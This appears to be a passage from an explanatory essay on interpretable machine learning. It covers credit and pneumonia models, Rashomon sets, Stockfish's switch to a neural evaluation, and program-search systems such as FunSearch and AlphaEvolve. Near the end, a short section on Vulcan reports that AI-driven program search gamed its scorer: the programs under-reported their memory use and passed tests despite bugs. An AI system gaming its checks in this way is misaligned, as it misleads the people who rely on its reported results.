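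Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe that model in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. It is an additive model, which means it scores each fact separately and adds up the points. For example, one of the 23 facts is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness. An estimate below 64 adds 1.80 points of risk, one from 64 to 70 adds 1.02, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.09. The team required that a better estimate never raise the predicted risk. They also sorted the facts into ten groups, such as missed payments. The model turns each group's points into a separate risk estimate, then combines the ten estimates.

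The team compared the model with standard methods, giving each method first the original values and then values sorted into ranges like the ones above.

| Method | Accuracy, original values | Accuracy, values in ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Readable additive model | not tested | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Best neural network tested | 69.9% | 73.1% |
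| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

Sorting the values into ranges improved the neural networks by more than three points, while the best methods in the last column differ by less than one point. Preparing the data therefore mattered more than choosing between a readable model and a black box. However, the comparison comes from the team that designed the winning model, and Rudin herself warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals'.

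*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes another, shorter entry, with just two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. FICO asked data scientists to predict each entry's outputs from its explanations and scored them on accuracy and speed. The two-rule model ranked first on this test. But it would make about 200 more wrong predictions in 10,000 than the best models, so a lender might still prefer the longer additive model.

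### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s effort to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Sending these patients home because of this rule would have put them in danger.

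The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have received extra care. They chose logistic regression instead, even though on one dataset its AUC was 0.77 and the neural network's was 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

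Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used an additive model:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

A doctor can look at each f as a graph. The age graph starts at −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 at 85. The model had one graph for each of 46 facts and ten more for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model roughly matched it.

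The additive model learned the same false pattern about asthma, but its graph made the error easy to see, and a doctor could delete or redraw the graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients got care sooner. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the rule-based system of the 1990s had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network probably had. A readable model trained alongside a black box can therefore miss some of the dangerous patterns the black box has learned.

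Readability helped here because the researchers already knew that asthma is dangerous. If the model had learned something false about an obscure blood test, they might have mistaken it for a discovery.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Flint reported Rudin's general reason for expecting readable models to exist, which is that if many models fit the data about equally well, one of them is probably simple. The name for this collection of models is the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event:

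Rashomon set = all models with loss ≤ lowest loss + ε

The analyst chooses ε, a small tolerance. To guess quickly whether the set is large, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model and checking whether they perform about the same. They did on both the Florida and the FICO data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives an older example from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO. Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well. One of these scorecards slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights.

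Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning randomness in outcomes that can make two people with identical records turn out differently. When outcomes are noisier, a simpler model's mistakes reduce its accuracy less. Suppose half of all defendants have a 70% chance of re-arrest and the other half have a 30% chance. Even the best possible model would be right only 70% of the time. A simpler model that put 5% of people in the wrong half would be right about those people 30% of the time, so its overall accuracy would be 68%. If the chances were 100% and 0%, the same mistakes would lower accuracy from 100% to 95%.

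*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains how noise also makes complex models harder to train. Random outcomes make a model's loss vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models do worse on new cases. Analysts then switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of models are about equally good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simple model must be among the good ones. The main condition is that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones, which is plausible for default risk but much less plausible for face recognition.

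This also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity returns when someone wants to explain a model they have already picked. A black box always gives the same answer for the same input, so its answers contain no noise, and an imitation has to reproduce all its quirks. A replacement trained on real outcomes can ignore any quirk that doesn't help prediction.

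Having many good models is also a problem, because they can disagree about the same person. In three of its ten runs on the Florida data, CORELS found a list with an extra rule that predicts yes for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. That list would predict yes for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, while the one above would predict no, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Rudin regards having a choice of models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (INFORMS, 2026) reports an April 2026 keynote in which she proposed that software should return all the good models so that users can compare them. A defendant's result would still depend on which model somebody chose, but the choice would at least be visible.

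### What the columns already contain

These examples all start from tables whose columns people can understand. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) notes that each of FICO's 23 facts is interpretable by itself, and that most methods perform almost equally well on such data. People had done part of the interpreting before any model used the table, for instance by deciding what counts as a missed payment.

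Even with such columns, a model with a simple form can be hard to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks, though many people believe they are. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or with heavily processed ones, may be harder to follow than a small network. Its weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

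Lipton's point about size applies to Caruana and colleagues' second case study, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model matched the best black box, with an AUC of 0.783, but the data had thousands of columns, and few doctors would look through a graph for each. Rudin has a stricter standard and wants models with only a handful of terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Barceló and colleagues' proofs about trees and linear classifiers are another reason not to treat any type of model as readable in itself.

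Short rules don't work on images, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has instead built neural networks with a more readable final stage. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. A user can see which parts it compared, but the way it measures similarity is also learned and remains opaque.

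### Neural networks for tables

Even for tabular data, results from newer neural networks cast doubt on the claim that black boxes are no more accurate than interpretable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rated them with the Elo system from chess, in which a model 400 points ahead of another should beat it about 91% of the time. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia, scored 1292. The top model scored 1569, so it should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about five datasets in six.

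Elo counts wins but not their size, so a model can earn a high rating by being slightly better every time. Erickson and colleagues also measured how far each model's error was above the lowest error any model achieved on each dataset. On average, the additive model's error would have to fall by 14.4% to match the lowest, compared with 6.4% for the top model. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 14.4% reduction in error would raise the AUC to about 0.83. That increase is larger than the gap between the leading models in the credit and pneumonia examples.

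The strongest models are now transformers trained in advance on many tables. Such a model reads the known cases in a new table and predicts the rest without adjusting its weights, which makes it convenient to use. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists a training time of about 5 seconds per thousand rows for its standard version, compared with about an hour for a tuned conventional network. In an October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), TabFM scored 1883, TabPFN-3 1729, and LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees, 1483 even after tuning. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure in the residual stream of an earlier TabPFN, but calls these models' data processing opaque.

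If Rudin's theory is right, the advantage of complex models should shrink where outcomes are noisy, and one benchmark is consistent with this. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) reports that TabPFN came first on 42 of 54 datasets. Its lead was narrowest on behavioural and social data, where its average rank was 3.10 and the next-best model's was 3.80, though this group contained only nine datasets.

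The overall rankings probably mix very noisy tasks with highly predictable ones, so they don't overturn the results for bail or credit. They do cast doubt on Rudin's stronger claim in 2025 that complex neural networks can't make meaningful progress on noisy problems. A court or bank needs to know how the models compare on its own data, and her proposed reporting rule would provide that comparison.

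Rudin has kept her main position. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she says that the data behind loan decisions, criminal risk predictions and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can correct the output, such as when software outlines organs in medical scans. She doesn't claim to have an alternative to large language models. She says researchers have "no idea" how to make these models interpretable because they don't yet know what interpretability would mean for them.

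## Stockfish's change from hand-written to learned evaluation

If simple models keep up with complex ones because of noise, readable programs should fall furthest behind where there is no noise. Chess has none, because the rules alone fix the result of every position under perfect play. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess engine, replaced a readable component of the program with a neural network and measured the difference in playing strength. According to the Stockfish project, the engine is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

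### Search and evaluation

A chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops somewhere and the evaluation scores the position reached, with a positive score if White is better and a negative one if Black is. The search then works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose White has two moves. Black can answer the first in ways that lead to scores of +3 or −1, and the second in ways that lead to +1 or 0. Black would choose −1 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second, even though the first could lead to +3.

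With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, looking 50 turns ahead would mean examining about 10⁷⁴ positions. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the engine avoids this by dropping moves that look bad, searching doubtful ones less deeply, and searching important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At great depth it considers only about 1.5 moves per turn on average, which reduces the total for 50 turns to around 640 million positions. But it also overlooks some short checkmates that a plain search would have found sooner.

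### Points for a rook, a knight and a pawn

Until 2020 the evaluation was a list of chess concepts, each with a weight. A 2022 copy of the code, Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, includes terms for material, king safety, threats and the number of squares each piece can reach. Stockfish's *pawns.cpp* covers pawn structure. Most terms have one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blends the two according to how many pieces remain.

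Suppose the two sides are equal except for three things. White has a rook on a file with no pawns. Black has doubled pawns (two on the same file), but also a knight on an outpost, a protected square where no white pawn can attack it.

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White's rook on an open file | +49 | +26 |
| Black's doubled pawns | +11 | +51 |
| Black's knight on an outpost | −54 | −34 |
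| Total | +6 | +43 |

Halfway between middlegame and endgame, the score is about +25. An older version counted 258 of these units as one pawn, so White is ahead by about a tenth of a pawn. The table also shows that White is ahead because Black's doubled pawns become a serious weakness once most pieces are gone, although Black's knight makes up for nearly everything in the middlegame.

Experts chose the concepts, and the developers tuned the weights on Fishtest, a system that tests changes to the engine by playing versions of it against each other many thousands of times.

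### A network built for speed

In August 2020 the developers added a second way to score positions, an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* credits the idea to Yu Nasu, who introduced it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The first network had 41,024 yes/no inputs. Nearly all of them stood for a king on one particular square together with another piece on another, such as "king on e1, white knight on f3". The Chess Programming Wiki puts the number of weights on these inputs at about 10.5 million, or 256 per input. To compute the first layer, the engine adds up the lists of 256 weights for all the inputs that are on, which can be 30 lists in a full position. But if White's knight goes from g1 to f3, only two of White's inputs change, so the engine can correct the old sums:

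new sums = old sums − weights for knight on g1 + weights for knight on f3

A few much smaller layers then turn the sums into a score. Even with this shortcut, the network roughly halves the number of positions the engine can search per second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. The network was worth using only if its scores were accurate enough to make up for the slower search.

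The developers trained the network to predict the scores that a search of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. A participant in *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion among users and developers, understood that these scores came from the version of Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation. A network trained on such scores can outplay the version that produced them because the search corrects some of the evaluation's mistakes. If the hand-written evaluation rates a position as equal but the search finds that White loses a queen three moves later, the network learns the lower score. It can then give similar positions a lower score without searching.

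### From 63% to 81%

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The network version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a lead of 92.77 Elo points. The Elo system converts a lead of D points into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For 92.77 points this gives 1/1.586, or 63.0%, which matches the game results. In a second test, with more time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89.47 points, equivalent to a score of 62.6%. The Elo figures are nearly equal, but the network version won almost five games for each one it lost in the second test, compared with fewer than three in the first. The second test had more draws, which pull the score toward 50% and make the difference look smaller.

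The network improved Stockfish's defence as well as its attack. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on the 2020 engine championship, describes the better defence as the biggest surprise for its commentator.

The documentation later listed the old evaluation as about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% for the network. That gap probably overstates how much strength a readable evaluation gives up, because the developers froze the hand-written terms in 2020 and kept improving the network. The first tests are a fairer comparison, though they compared a new network with terms that people had been refining for years. Stockfish gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, including the jump from the network itself. At that rate, the readable evaluation was about one year of progress behind the network at first and about three years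 behind later.

Stockfish remained very strong without its neural network. A user in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* ran version 16 with the network disabled and placed it among the top 14 or 15 engines. Losing 250 points is unacceptable to someone who wants to win engine tournaments, but a player who wants to know why a position is bad might gladly give them up.

### Deleting the old code

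The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three years after adding the network. By 2022 the engine normally used it only when more than seven pieces remained and one side was far ahead, because it was faster than the network and such positions don't need a precise score. The developers deleted it in July 2023, and *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), a build from that month, includes the change.

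The developers gave their reasons in a note that accompanied the deletion, which Next Chess Move reproduces as *Remove classical evaluation*. The old terms made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and contributed only about 2 Elo points. The developers had hoped to draw on the terms for new network inputs or search improvements, but this had not happened. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without the terms scored about 49.7%. In the note, the developers weigh playing strength against upkeep and don't mention the loss of explanations.

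Some users objected. One argued in the project's discussion that the change would have failed the usual test for simplifying the code, and that even 3 Elo points mean a lot for an engine this strong. Another replied that a second, smaller network already did the same job and was worth more. Version 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, included that small network for positions that are easily decided.

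In 2026, Stockfish 19 removed the small network too because, according to the release notes, it had performed poorly in some positions. The new version is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and still wins engine championships. Its network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine, so it no longer learns from hand-written terms, even indirectly.

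People still decide what information the network receives. Version 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats and pawn structure were also categories in the old evaluation, but training now determines what each is worth and how they combine.

### What users can still read

The rules of chess and the search are still ordinary code. The network can't make Stockfish play an illegal move, since it only scores positions that legal moves have produced. If the engine reports a forced checkmate, a person can check it move by move without trusting the network.

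Most choices are less clear-cut. A user can see the line of play Stockfish expects and the score at the end of it, but not why one quiet move is better than another. The old version could print a table with rows for king safety, passed pawns and other factors. A user can still remove a piece and see how much the network's score changes, but this post-hoc explanation leaves out how the piece works with the others.

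A Stockfish score of +1 used to mean an advantage of roughly one extra pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. The developers changed the unit partly because the network's scores had little to do with counting material.

Reading the search code doesn't show how much each part matters either. In 2018 the developer Joost VandeVondele switched off the search techniques one at a time and played 60,000 games without each to measure its effect, as recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*. The experiment resembles the deletion tests that researchers run on neural networks. Such findings also go out of date. In 2025 another developer deleted comments that gave the Elo value of pieces of code, calling them "completely outdated" and potentially misleading, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250809-0704* shows.

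### Were the old scores transparent?

The printed table left out some of the steps that determined the final score. In *Stockfish eval output*, a forum user, zenpawn, posted an ending in which White has a bishop and a pawn about to promote, and Black has only a king. The endgame total in the table was 4.64, but the final score was 0.08. The position is a draw because White's bishop can't control the corner square where the pawn would promote. Stockfish scaled the score down for this reason, but the table had no row for the scaling. The rows also added up to 4.95, not the printed total of 4.64. In another ending, a queen against a rook, every row was 0.00 but the final score was 5.72, because a special rule for that ending supplied the whole score.

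Within a few posts, other users traced the 0.08 to a small bonus for the side to move, and one quoted the line of code that added it. By 2022 the table had a row for corrections like the scaling, although special endings still bypassed it. The summary was incomplete, but people could always find the full reason for a score in the code, whereas nobody could have traced a network's score to a line of code in this way.

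Interactions between terms are harder to follow. For king safety, the code adds up danger points and, if there are more than 100, squares the total and divides it by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. A knight that can safely give check adds 805 points, and a rook adds 1,071. Ignoring the smaller terms, the penalty is 158 units for the knight alone and 280 for the rook alone, but 859 for both together, nearly twice the sum. If the attacker has no queen, the code subtracts 873 points before squaring, and the penalty for both falls to 245. The penalty for a knight check therefore depends on the other terms. The Chess Programming Wiki warns that hidden dependencies between terms can make an evaluation hard to maintain.

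There is also no chess reason for 805 as opposed to 780. The developers kept the value because it did well in test games, and a network's weight has its value for roughly the same reason. The mathematician Claude Shannon recognized this limit in 1950. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, quotes his remark that principles of evaluation have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that counterexamples probably exist for all of them.

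The old evaluation therefore falls somewhere between a short rule list and a network. It had hundreds of tuned numbers rather than millions, and each applied under a condition that a programmer had written down. The term labeled "rook on an open file" applied only when a rook was on an open file, so Wentworth's worry that a label may not match what a part tracks hardly arises. A reader could work out what had produced a score, but often not why those weights gave good play.

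### Beyond chess

Stockfish's developers could measure how much the readable, hand-written evaluation added to playing strength because chess engines are easy to test. With 100,000 games, they could detect a difference of 2 Elo points, or about 0.3 percentage points of expected score. A lender can test predictions on old records, but it can't replay the same applicants' lives under two different lending policies. Such easy measurement also favours the qualities being measured. Stockfish's developers judge every change by Elo, which doesn't measure how clearly the engine's evaluations can be explained.

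The size of the gap between hand-written and learned evaluation in chess doesn't carry over to fields as noisy as bail or credit decisions, because chess evaluation can always be made more accurate.

Stockfish's division between readable code for the rules and a network for judgement may generalise, but only to domains whose rules people can write down in full. Stockfish's search can compute exactly which position follows each move, whereas four decades of work on Cyc didn't produce a comparable account of what happens when someone melts a statue. In a domain without exact rules, an engine would have to learn the consequences of its actions as well as their value, so its search would also depend on a learned model.

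## Learning systems whose product is not a neural network

People wrote the readable parts of Stockfish by hand, and the part that learned was a neural network. A different system could learn for itself and store what it learned in a form people can read. Some researchers fix the format of the learned model in advance so that every number in it describes something recognisable, such as an object's position. Others have a computer search for a program that does the task well, and keep only the program.

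### A game player made of objects and motions

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns simple video games from screen pixels, without a neural network or gradient descent. Several of the researchers work at VERSES, which sells this approach to AI and so gains from good results.

AXIOM combines four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several sources, called components, each with its own simple probability distribution. The four models have different jobs:

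- The slot model groups pixels into objects. Each object is a blob with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one ball applies to similar balls.
- The transition model is a list of motions that all objects share, such as falling or moving left.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether the player will gain or lose points. It uses the object's type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

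Each motion is a linear rule:

next state = D × current state + b

Suppose one rule moves a ball two pixels to the right in every frame by adding 2 to its horizontal position, and another subtracts 2. Once AXIOM has processed frames in which the ball turns back at a wall, the recurrent model gives the second rule a high probability whenever a ball gets close to a wall. A person could read this directly from the recurrent model's component for that situation.

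AXIOM adds components as it plays, up to a fixed limit. For each new observation, it works out how probable each existing component makes it, and creates a new component if none does well enough:

highest probability from an existing component < α × probability from a blank component

If α is 0.1 and a blank component gives the observation a probability of 0.01, AXIOM adds a component only when no existing one reaches 0.001. Every 500 frames, it tries merging pairs of components in the recurrent model and keeps the mergers that improve its predictions of points and motions, according to a set measure. For example, if it has lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those events produces a general rule that it loses points when the ball hits the bottom edge, even where the ball has never landed.

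To choose a move, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and favors those that should earn points or provide new information about the game.

### Results after 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues built ten games with plain, single-coloured shapes. They compared AXIOM with two neural networks designed to learn quickly, BBF and DreamerV3, and gave each system 10,000 steps of play. The table shows the average total score over ten runs for six of the games.

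| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM had the highest average score in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two. It scored lower than both networks in Drive and Cross, although the paper's text describes it as at least equal in every game. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, but rose from −68 to −34 in Cross.

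These results are good evidence that a readable model can learn quickly, but only when its assumptions suit the task. The networks had to learn that the screen contains objects, whereas AXIOM's builders built this assumption into AXIOM. Where the networks had done no better than chance, they improved with more than 10,000 steps.

AXIOM's format also let researchers correct it. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to learn their behaviour again. Because the researchers knew which numbers stood for colour, they could make AXIOM identify the objects by shape alone, and its performance recovered. Researchers who use SAEs on a neural network first have to find out whether and where it represents colour.

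AXIOM's finished models contained between 0.3 and 1.6 million numbers, far fewer than BBF's 6.5 million or DreamerV3's 420 million, but still too many for anyone to read through. A person can plot the components on the screen and see where the model predicts a loss of points, but this is more like looking something up than understanding the whole model.

Heins and colleagues say AXIOM's main limitation is its hand-built assumptions. Its builders specified only the kinds of fact it could learn, which is much less work than writing the facts themselves, as Cyc's staff did. But somebody still has to know what kinds of fact a domain contains. The researchers hope that later versions will learn these kinds automatically and so be able to handle Atari games or Minecraft. Such a system might lose the labels that make AXIOM readable.

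### The Loughborough prototype

A group at Loughborough University has proposed a different replacement for neural networks. The university's April 2026 announcement, *End of ‘black box’ AI?*, describes a prototype built on a "plastic vector field". The system's state is like a ball on a surface. An arrow at every point shows which way the ball will move next and how fast, and together the arrows make up the vector field. The field is plastic because incoming information changes the arrows.

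The idea dates back to at least 2011, when *Self-shaping dynamical systems and learning* (Janson and Marsden) described a system that starts with no arrows and lets random inputs gradually create them. In one version, the arrows follow the slopes of a landscape, which under certain conditions takes the shape of the inputs' probability distribution. Plotting the landscape would then show which inputs had been common.

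The 2026 prototype learned musical notes and short phrases without supervision, and picked out and stored colours from cartoon images. According to the university, it kept old memories when it learned new ones and did not form false memories. The university describes the prototype as relatively simple and says it needs scaling up for real use.

Alexander Balanov, one of the researchers, makes the stronger claim that neural networks are hard to explain because their design makes it "impossible to fully control how they learn and store information". *Conceptual model of a cognitive system* (2016), an earlier paper from the same line of research, notes that biological neural networks can also reshape their arrows, but only within bounds, and proposes systems whose arrows can change freely. An artificial network has a similar restriction, because it can change its arrows only by changing its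 weights, and one weight usually affects many arrows. Storing a new memory can therefore disturb an old one.

This is a plausible account of why networks are hard to control, but it doesn't show that nobody can explain them afterward. Nanda and colleagues recovered their network's algorithm for modular addition even though they had no control over how the network stored it.

The prototype was also tested only on colours, which have three coordinates, so the tests don't address the hardest problem for a vector field, the number of dimensions. If a system stored one arrow at every point of a grid with 100 values per coordinate, colours would take a million arrows, while inputs with ten coordinates would take 10²⁰. A more compact way of storing the field might work, but one stored number would have to affect many arrows, as a network's weights do. People also can't look at a landscape with more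 than a few dimensions, so it is unclear how transparent the prototype would remain if scaled up.

### Searching for programs

A program in an ordinary programming language can express far more than a set of blobs or arrows. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, searches for such programs in a loop:

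1. It picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. It shows them to a language model, which writes a new version.
3. It runs the new program and scores the result.
4. If the program works, it goes into the database.

The researchers usually wrote the outline of the program themselves and let FunSearch change only one short function. They needed about a million attempts by the language model.

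One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible on a grid without any three lying in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. The grid has nine points in two dimensions and 6,561 in eight. For the eight-dimensional grid, FunSearch found a program that chooses 512 points, more than anyone had managed before. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large.

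Reading the code led to a further result on a related problem. The researchers noticed that a program treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three, checked that the set it produced had the same symmetry, and then told FunSearch to look only for symmetric sets. FunSearch had already raised a known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. The researchers probably would not have noticed the symmetry from a list of points alone, since the largest of the new symmetric sets has 237,984 members.

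### A packing rule that experts could read

FunSearch also wrote programs for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined these programs closely. The easiest to read, c12, is for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item:

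| Space left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if there is a tie. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two bins have room, one with 75 units free and the other with 90. The usual "best fit" rule would choose the fuller bin and leave 15 units, which no later item could use because the smallest item has size 20. The c12 program scores the fuller bin 0.97 and the other 0.99, so it chooses the emptier bin and leaves 30 units that a later item might fill.

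An empty bin is always available and leaves at least 50 units, so the program never chooses a bin that would leave between 8 and 21. The middle rows could all have the same low score without changing any decision. The program can therefore be summarized in one sentence: it uses a bin if the item almost fills it, and otherwise uses the first bin that keeps a useful amount of space. It improved on best fit by an average of 2.0% on sets of 500 items, but did worse than best fit on sets of fewer than 90.

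### A packing rule that they could not

For another mix of item sizes, FunSearch did much better. With 100,000 items, it used only 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. But the best program for these items, c14, is much harder to follow. It starts by giving each bin this score, where b is the bin's free space, s is the item's size and c is the maximum capacity:

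score = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

It then reverses the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Last, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. A bin's position in the list has no obvious connection with how well an item fits. Herrmann and Pallez write that they could get no further by reading the code alone, and they had to run several sets of experiments to find out how these few lines behave.

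This weakens the claim by Romera-Paredes and colleagues that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. They support the claim by comparing the programs with lists of numbers, which is a low standard. A person can read every symbol in c14 and still have to study its behavior from the outside, much as researchers study a neural network.

However, a rule didn't have to be obscure to perform well. Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own rule with two adjustable numbers. One sets how tight a fit must be to count as tight, and the other sets how much space to keep when the fit isn't tight. They report that their rule is simpler and more efficient than the programs FunSearch found, and works on a wider range of problems.

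### A scheduler for Google's data centres

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines of code where FunSearch changed 10 to 20. One of its most useful results is still very short. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a formula that helps Google decide which machine should run a computing job:

score = −(C + M + M/C + C/M)

C is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and M is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, M is 0.125 and the score is −4.875, so the job goes to the first machine. The last two terms penalise a mismatch between the shares, because a machine that runs out of processors can't use its remaining memory.

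By Google's measurements, the formula saves an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources from going to waste. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the formula had been in use for over a year. Novikov and colleagues chose it over training a neural network because it performed better and engineers could understand, debug and predict it.

Readability therefore did not reduce performance here, unlike in Stockfish. The formula uses only four numbers about each job and machine, so the task is closer to the short tables on which Rudin's rule lists do well than to chess. The formula can also do little damage, because it only ranks machines that other software has already found able to run the job.

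AlphaEvolve's longer programs are less clear. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known since 1969. It did this by rewriting a search program in 15 rounds of changes, which increased the number of adjustable settings from 2 to 13. The code's comments can mislead. One describes a step that replaces values at random to encourage exploration. But the program runs this step only after reconstructing the answer it is about to score, so the replaced values affect some side penalties and not the main error. Wentworth's warning about names also applies to comments, since neither affects what the program does.

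This hardly matters for matrix multiplication, because anyone can check that the 48 multiplications give the right product without knowing how the program found them. A scheduling formula makes new decisions every day, so its users have more reason to understand it.

### What the scorer misses

Both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve still search with a neural network that nobody can fully explain. This is acceptable if people can check the finished program, because then they don't have to trust the model that wrote it. But the automatic scorer is not a sufficient check.

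*Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for programs that decide what a computer keeps in its fast memory. After fifty rounds, the programs appeared to be 3–5.1% better than a simple standard rule. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty programs under-reported how much memory they used, which accounted for part of the improvement. Some programs with memory-safety bugs had also passed the tests. The search had exploited gaps in the scoring, as gradient descent can exploit gaps in a loss, but people could find the problem by reading the programs.

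### Turning small networks into Python

Researchers can also train a neural network on a task and then extract the algorithm it learned. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates this. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next.

MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs the task without mistakes and then simplifies its weights. It records the hidden states and groups those that are nearly identical. This grouping allows MIPS to describe the network's behaviour in a lookup table, which lists the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. MIPS then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them in Python.

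A network trained to add binary numbers had four groups of hidden states, one for each combination of two bits. MIPS turned it into these two rules, applied to one column of digits at a time:

output = 1 if an odd number of (carry, first digit, second digit) are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1, otherwise 0

This is ordinary column addition. For 1 + 1 with no incoming carry, the output is 0 and the new carry is 1. The researchers also used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

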